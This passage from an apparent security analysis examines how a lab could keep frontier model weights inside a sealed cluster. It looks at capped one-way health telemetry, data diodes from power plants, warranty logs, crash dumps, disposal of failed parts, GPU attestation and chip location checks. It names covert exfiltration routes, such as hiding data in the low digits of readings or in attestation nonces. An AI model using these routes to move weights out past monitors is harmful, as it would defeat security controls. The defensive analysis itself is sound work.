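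How much a cap on telemetry helps depends on the size of the cluster's other outbound flows. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user of a text chatbot receives 240,000 bits, or 30 kB, a day. They assume 100 million daily users for a service like GPT-4, which comes to 3 TB a day, or 35 MB per second. A cluster serving that many people already sends out enough data to carry the 1 TB model three times a day, so limiting its telemetry to 2 kB per second would add almost no protection. A cap is most useful on a training cluster with no customers, where health data may be the largest continuous outbound flow.

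Labs could shrink the customer traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* found that asking a model to rewrite its answer briefly, then compressing the result, reduced the text to about 3% of its original size. At that ratio, the 35 MB per second would fall to around 1 MB per second, which is still 500 times the health stream.

The same paper also tested a much more extreme arrangement, in which a weaker model writes the answers and asks a stronger one yes-or-no questions about them. Ten one-bit replies closed between 23% and 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. If the weaker model ran outside the boundary, a strong model sending ten replies for each of 1,000 requests a second would send out 1.25 kB per second. That is about as much as the health summary, and both would draw on the same outbound budget.

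In that case, the lab should reserve a minimum share for node states and fatal events. Otherwise, heavy customer demand could crowd out reports that machines are failing.

### One-way gateways in power plants

Power plants have sent machine data to their suppliers through one-way gateways for years. Inside the gateway, a fibre connects a device that can only transmit light to one that can only receive it. In the design that OPSWAT (2024) describes, the manufacturer disables every other path in hardware, and a second fibre can carry a spare copy of the data. A lab that used the second fibre would need a rate cap that covered both.

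A one-way link makes attacks harder even when the outgoing data isn't secret. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes in its security manual that an attacker can't use the same path both to break in and to take information out. Someone stealing model weights from a restricted cluster would also have to send them without learning which pieces were lost in transit.

Owl Cyber Defense's *Gas Turbine Vendor Enables Secure Remote Monitoring of Turbine* describes a gas power plant where malware destroyed data and disabled hundreds of servers. The plant disconnected its control network from the outside, which also cut off the turbine maker, whose service contract depended on remote monitoring. The plant and the turbine maker restored the link with a one-way gateway. The maker changed its software so that the plant pushed out performance data and alarms using UDP, a network protocol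 that doesn't require replies.

Others use the data to plan maintenance. Owl Cyber Defense's *Gas Turbine Support Vendor Enables Centralized Remote Operation & Maintenance Monitoring* describes a company that looks after more than 60 turbines at several sites and uses data sent one way to decide when to send a technician. A GPU vendor would respond to a predicted hardware failure in much the same way.

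Most monitoring software works by querying a server and receiving a reply, which a one-way link doesn't allow. Suppliers solve this by keeping a copy of the server outside. Waterfall Security's *Waterfall for GE On-Site Monitor (OSM)* explains that the gateway updates a replica of the plant's monitoring server, and engineers at the turbine maker GE query the replica as if they were on site. A GPU operator could do the same with a Prometheus database outside the boundary, filled only with the summary. Existing dashboards would then work, although most of their charts would be empty.

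Waterfall Security's *Securing The Digital Nuclear Generation Perimeter* describes an American power producer that copies live nuclear plant data to its business network in this way. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, lists one-way techniques among the methods for passing data from the systems that run a plant to those used for maintenance and diagnosis. According to OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, the US nuclear regulator prefers, in its cybersecurity guidance, one-way flow for monitoring safety systems from outside networks.

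The nuclear industry may become less strict. Sandia (2026), a US national laboratory, contrasts today's plants, which rely heavily on physical isolation, with a newer approach that relies more on software boundaries and allows remote operation.

Turbine makers don't always accept one-way data either, because they sometimes need to adjust the machine. GE Power's *Cyber Security Related Supplemental Information for Monitoring & Diagnostics (M&D) Products* (2021) recommends a filter that lets through only the traffic needed for monitoring and remote tuning, and a locked switch box that keeps the remote-access router powered off until staff have arranged a session. A GPU operator could use a similar switch to admit a vendor's engineer in an emergency, but the outbound cap would have to stay in place while the switch was on.

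These examples show that suppliers can do useful work with data that flows only outward, but they are weaker evidence that a narrow, fixed-rate stream would be enough. Most of the accounts come from companies that sell gateways, and they don't include how much data crosses or how often frames go missing. The plant operators wanted to keep attackers from reaching the controls and had little reason to limit how much turbine data left, whereas a lab worries most about what goes out.

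### Data centres and AI labs

In data centres, the gateways mostly separate the building's control systems from its ordinary computers. Waterfall Security's *Engineering Grade Protection for Data Center OT Systems* describes them copying data from power and cooling equipment to the business network while preventing ransomware from travelling the other way. Uptime Institute presents them as a way to share live data while keeping the protection of an air gap.

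Its June 2026 analysis argues that sealing off live data is becoming hard to justify, but warns that live exchange means leaving network ports open all the time and that read-only access doesn't prevent a break-in. It predicts that most operators will keep resisting live exchange until someone resolves these concerns.

The argument for sharing is based on uptime and efficiency in ordinary data centres, where the building's data is more useful shared than hidden. It is weaker for a cluster holding frontier weights, because the lab can use its live data inside the boundary. A fixed-rate summary is a compromise that gives outsiders a live view without an open-ended connection.

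No AI operator appears to have published a design for a fixed-rate outbound stream, or measurements from one. The nearest public example is Anthropic's limit on outbound traffic, which sets a maximum but not necessarily a constant rate. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which reports that limit, also recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule for servers that answer customers, requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request. Health data would break that rule because the readings aren't sent in response to outside requests. A separate line with its own clock would avoid the conflict, since the lab would know exactly how many frames to expect and could treat any extra one as an intrusion.

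## What health data will not fit through a narrow stream?

A fixed-rate stream of summaries can report that a GPU has failed, but the manufacturer may want megabytes of logs before it replaces the part. It may also want the part itself, which can still hold data. A crash dump can contain the model weights. Checking whether a GPU is genuine, or which country it is in, usually requires exchanging data with an outside computer.

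### Evidence for a warranty claim

The serial and board numbers that NVIDIA tracks for warranty purposes would fit in one of the illustrative cluster's 64-byte event records, but diagnosis takes more data. NVIDIA's support engineers normally start from a report that the customer generates with a script supplied with the GPU driver. The script collects system logs, hardware listings and driver settings into one compressed file. For a suspected hardware fault, the engineers may also ask for the results of a field diagnostic, a test that runs while the GPU is idle. Server makers have their own versions of the report, such as Dell's SupportAssist collection and HPE's Active Health System log.

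These files vary in size with the machine and the length of its logs. If a typical one were 10 MB, sending it would take 17 hours at the cluster's limit of 159 bytes per second, or three hours in the spare capacity of a 2 kB stream. At IBM's highest failure rate, 625 cases a month would produce 75 GB a year, 15 times the 5 GB that RAND's SL4 limit allows after its safety margin.

The contents of NVIDIA's report are also a problem. Besides free text in its system logs, the report can include a block of encoded driver data that only NVIDIA's own tools can interpret, so nobody at the lab can confirm what the block contains.

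### Releasing files after a person has read them

The usual way to get a file out of a restricted network is to have a person review it. US defence contractors use a procedure called assured file transfer to move unclassified files off a classified computer. A trained employee copies the files, routine transfers use only simple formats such as plain text, and someone who knows the subject checks the files for classified information.

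It is impractical for a person to read a whole diagnostic file. Ten megabytes of text is about 1.7 million words, which would take more than 100 hours to read. An extract is more realistic. An engineer inside could pull out the error messages from the minutes around the fault, the firmware versions and the diagnostic result. These would total about 20 kB, which a second person could read in under 15 minutes. Even 625 extracts a month would total only 150 MB a year, or 3% of the 5 GB allowance.

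Human review works well against accidental leaks, because a reviewer can recognise a project name. It is much weaker against an attacker who has hidden data in the last digits of the readings, so released files should count towards the same outbound budget as the health stream. Software can reduce this risk by rebuilding each extract from a fixed list of fields instead of copying the original lines.

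The manufacturer may refuse a claim without the full file. Before buying the hardware, when it has the most leverage, a lab should get the vendor to agree to accept extracts or send an engineer to read the full file on site. The lab also has to release extracts quickly, because staff will be tempted to photograph the screen if it takes a week.

### Crash dumps

A crash dump copies a computer's memory at the moment of a failure so that an engineer can work out what the machine was doing. On a node that is training or running a model, much of that memory holds the model's weights.

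An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory. If the illustrative 1 TB model runs on 16 of them, with the weights split evenly, a full memory dump from one GPU would contain 62.5 GB of the model, and dumps from all 16 positions would contain all of it. A vendor's engineer who asked for a dump after each of 16 failures might end up with most of the model without anyone intending it. An outbound limit would block such transfers, since a single 80 GB dump would take 16 years to send at 159 bytes per second. The risk is that staff will look for a way round the limit when a training run has stopped.

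Engineers can make smaller dumps. The Linux tools that save the operating system's memory after a crash can leave out pages belonging to ordinary programs, and NVIDIA's debugging tools can leave out the GPU's main memory, where the weights are stored. These dumps are far smaller but can still reveal sensitive information, because the GPU's registers may hold a few of the numbers it was working on, and the program running on it may show how the lab trains its models.

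The SL5 draft uses encrypted disks for large transfers between enclaves. A disk can carry a dump that is too large for the stream, but the recipient needs the key to read it and can then see any sensitive data it contains. This method suits a lab with two protected sites and a specialist at only one of them. If the recipient is outside the protected sites, the dump should stay where it is, and the lab should send out an engineer's conclusions instead.

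### Reproducing the fault without the weights

A lab can avoid exposing most sensitive data by reproducing the fault on machines that have never held the weights. A model of the same shape filled with random numbers puts a similar load on the GPUs, memory and network. If this test crashes too, the lab can send the vendor complete logs and dumps, or give the vendor's engineers a remote login. The test program should also be simplified, because the real training code would reveal the lab's methods.

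Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory runs El Capitan, a supercomputer for classified nuclear weapons work, alongside Tuolumne, an unclassified machine with the same design and about a tenth of the size. The laboratory ran unclassified work on El Capitan before moving it to the classified network, so the manufacturers could deal with many early faults while the machine held no secrets. An AI lab could similarly keep the model weights off a new GPU cluster until the first weeks of testing are over.

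This method suits software and firmware bugs, because the same code has the same bugs on other machines. A hardware fault such as a cracked solder joint exists only on one machine, so the lab has to test that machine. It can wipe the node, start it from a clean disk and run the vendor's tests inside the boundary, so the logs will contain nothing from the training run. Faults that appear only when thousands of nodes work together may not show up on a small cluster. Faults that depend on particular values in memory won't show up either, since random weights won't match those values.

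### Bringing the vendor's engineers to the machine

Control MA-4 in NIST's catalogue of security controls sets rules for outsiders who repair sensitive computers remotely. The organisation must approve and monitor each session, use strong authentication, keep records and close the connection afterwards. For high-security systems, the remote engineer must also work from a computer as well protected as the one under repair. Otherwise, the organisation must remove the faulty component from the system and wipe it before the engineer works on it. Few vendors could match the security of an SL5 enclave in a support office, so the second option is the realistic one. MA-4 therefore has much the same effect as the outbound cap, because remote engineers can work on wiped equipment but not on a live node.

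MA-5 requires the organisation to keep a list of authorised maintenance staff and to have someone with the right access and technical knowledge supervise any visitor who isn't on it. For high-security systems, escorts must have full security clearance. Before the visitor starts work, staff must also wipe the machine's volatile memory (which loses its contents without power) and remove or disconnect its permanent storage.

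These rules are practical for a GPU node, since staff can shut it down and remove its disks in minutes. The added labor is mostly in escorting outside engineers. If they handled all 625 monthly failures at two hours each, escorting them would take 1,250 hours a month, or about eight full-time staff. The lab would cut that sharply by training its own technicians to swap parts and reserving outside visits for faults they can't identify.

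A laptop that a visiting engineer connects to a faulty node could carry out far more than a year's worth of health data, so the lab should own the laptop and keep it on site. An engineer who is stuck will want to call colleagues, and even a short conversation could disclose some of the lab's techniques, so the lab may prefer to review written questions and pass them on.

### Failed parts that go back to the manufacturer

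Under an ordinary warranty, the customer receives a replacement and returns the failed part. The risk depends on what kind of memory the part contains:

| Part | What it may still hold | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Weights, checkpoints, logs and keys | Keep and destroy |
| GPU | Firmware, serial number and error history; the main memory empties without power | Return after checks, or destroy if the lab wants no risk |
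| Main memory module | Nothing lasting | Return after time without power |
| Network adapter | Firmware and settings | Reset and return, or destroy |
| Server mainboard with its BMC | Logs, passwords and network settings | Wipe if it still works, otherwise destroy |

Drives matter by far the most, since a single 4 TB drive could hold four copies of the illustrative model. Encryption helps because erasing the key makes the contents unreadable, but a dead drive may not respond to the erase command. Unless the key is stored somewhere else, the owner then has to shred the drive.

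A GPU's main memory loses its contents within seconds to minutes after the power goes off, or more slowly at low temperatures, so staff should leave the part unpowered for a while before it leaves their control. The small permanent memory that holds the GPU's firmware is a poor way to steal a model. If an attacker could hide 1 MB in every returned GPU, stealing 100 GB would take 100,000 GPUs, or more than 13 years at 625 returns a month. However, 1 MB is enough to hold a password or a key.

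Manufacturers sell contracts that let customers keep failed parts. Dell's "Keep Your Hard Drive" and HPE's "Defective Media Retention" cover drives, and both companies offer broader versions that cover other components. A buyer needs to check whether the broader contract includes GPUs, which are the most expensive parts, and whether the manufacturer will accept a certificate of destruction instead of the returned part. Many server makers also publish a statement of volatility for each model, which lists every chip that can store data and how to clear it.

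Besides paying for the contract, a lab that keeps every failed part also prevents the manufacturer from examining them, so the manufacturer may never find out why they failed. As a compromise, the lab could return GPUs from its clean test cluster and destroy those that have held weights. NIST's control MA-2 requires an organisation to approve each removal of equipment for outside repair and to wipe the equipment before it leaves.

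### Attestation

A lab may also want proof that a GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware, since a tampered chip could defeat other protections. In Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA provides the proof through an exchange with its own servers:

1. The agent on the node asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration, which NVIDIA calls evidence.
2. The GPU signs the evidence with a certificate on the chip that traces back to NVIDIA.
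3. The agent sends the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service compares it with reference values that NVIDIA produces whenever it builds the firmware.
5. The service reports a pass or a fail, which appears on the customer's dashboard.

NVIDIA says an operator can run this daily check as often as every five minutes. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

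The evidence and certificates may be too large for a narrow stream. If they came to 5 kB per GPU, a daily check of the illustrative cluster would produce 500 MB, or 5.8 kB per second, nearly three times the stream's full 2 kB per second. A one-bit result per GPU would take only 12.5 kB a day.

That makes it worth running the verifier inside, and NVIDIA publishes one that does the comparison on the customer's own machine. It normally contacts NVIDIA for reference values and certificate revocations, but both flow inward, so the lab could import them through a one-way gateway whenever it updates the firmware or receives a new revocation list. The verifier should run on a separate machine from the nodes it checks. Its revocation list will be somewhat out of date, so a certificate that NVIDIA revoked yesterday might still pass today.

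The verifier also sends each GPU a random number to include in its signed answer, which stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. That number is 32 bytes long, as long as a disk encryption key. If evidence leaves the site and a compromised node can choose the number, the node could put a stolen key there, and the signed report would look normal. The trusted verifier must therefore choose the number.

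An internal verifier is enough for a lab that wants to check its own machines, but not for an outsider who distrusts the lab, because the lab controls the verifier. The lab could let the outsider choose 100 GPUs a day and then send the full evidence for those GPUs, which would use about 6 bytes per second. If 1% of the GPUs were fake, 300 random checks over three days would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

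### Location checks on exported chips

Governments want data from GPUs for a different reason, which is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers move them there through other countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require a way to detect chips that buyers have diverted.

The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) required location verification on each covered chip within 180 days of the law taking effect. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible. It allows a year and accepts other methods, and the Commerce Department would decide which method applies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's definition of a security mechanism, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's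 approved site. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as inspections, written attestations from companies, and location signals known as pings.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

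The amendment text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would apply the requirement to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The requirement would cover a lab's cluster in Norway but not the same lab's cluster in the United States. NVIDIA plans to require Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds abroad and describes it as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company has given no start date.

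#### Why a ping fails at a sealed site

In a ping check, a server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects the method to place a chip in the right country. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

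Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from a chip within 100 km. Extra delay can only make the chip look farther away. An accuracy of 20 miles (32 km) allows about a third of a millisecond of extra delay.

A sealed site can't meet that requirement. A one-way gateway blocks either the incoming question or the outgoing answer, depending on its direction. Even with a gateway in each direction, a reply might wait up to half a second for the next frame of the fixed-rate stream. In that time, light could travel through 50,000 km of fibre and back. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the reply would be consistent with a chip anywhere in the world.

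If each reply took 128 bytes, checking all 100,000 GPUs once a month would average only about 5 bytes per second. The obstacle is that the lab would need a fast two-way line, with a very low hardware limit on outgoing data, into a network that is supposed to have no incoming connections. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects to the bill on similar grounds, arguing that mandatory location features could create new weaknesses in the chips.

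The sponsors' early ideas would have been even harder on an isolated cluster. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Licences could come in through a one-way gateway, but a missed renewal might shut down a whole training run. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft it examined postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

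#### Sending an inspector instead

An audit requires someone to visit the site, but almost no data has to leave it. The inspector could choose 300 GPUs at random, read the serial numbers from the boards and compare them with the export records. If 1% of the chips were missing, this check would have the same 95% chance of revealing a problem. The inspector would be an escorted visitor under MA-5 and could leave with a single page of results. NVIDIA already checks chips at customers' sites after shipment and plans to continue.

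Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a dishonest owner could move chips back or hide evidence before the inspector arrives. Pings don't have this weakness. Unannounced visits are awkward at a site that has to vet everyone who enters, but the lab could clear a small group of inspectors in advance and let any of them visit at short notice.

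Pings can also be faked, since a smuggler who extracted a chip's signing key could leave a cheap computer at the approved address to answer them. CSIS found that the draft did not specify how to verify location if someone compromised the chip's secure hardware. An audit is the better choice for a sealed cluster abroad if the Commerce Department accepts it as a complete substitute for pings.
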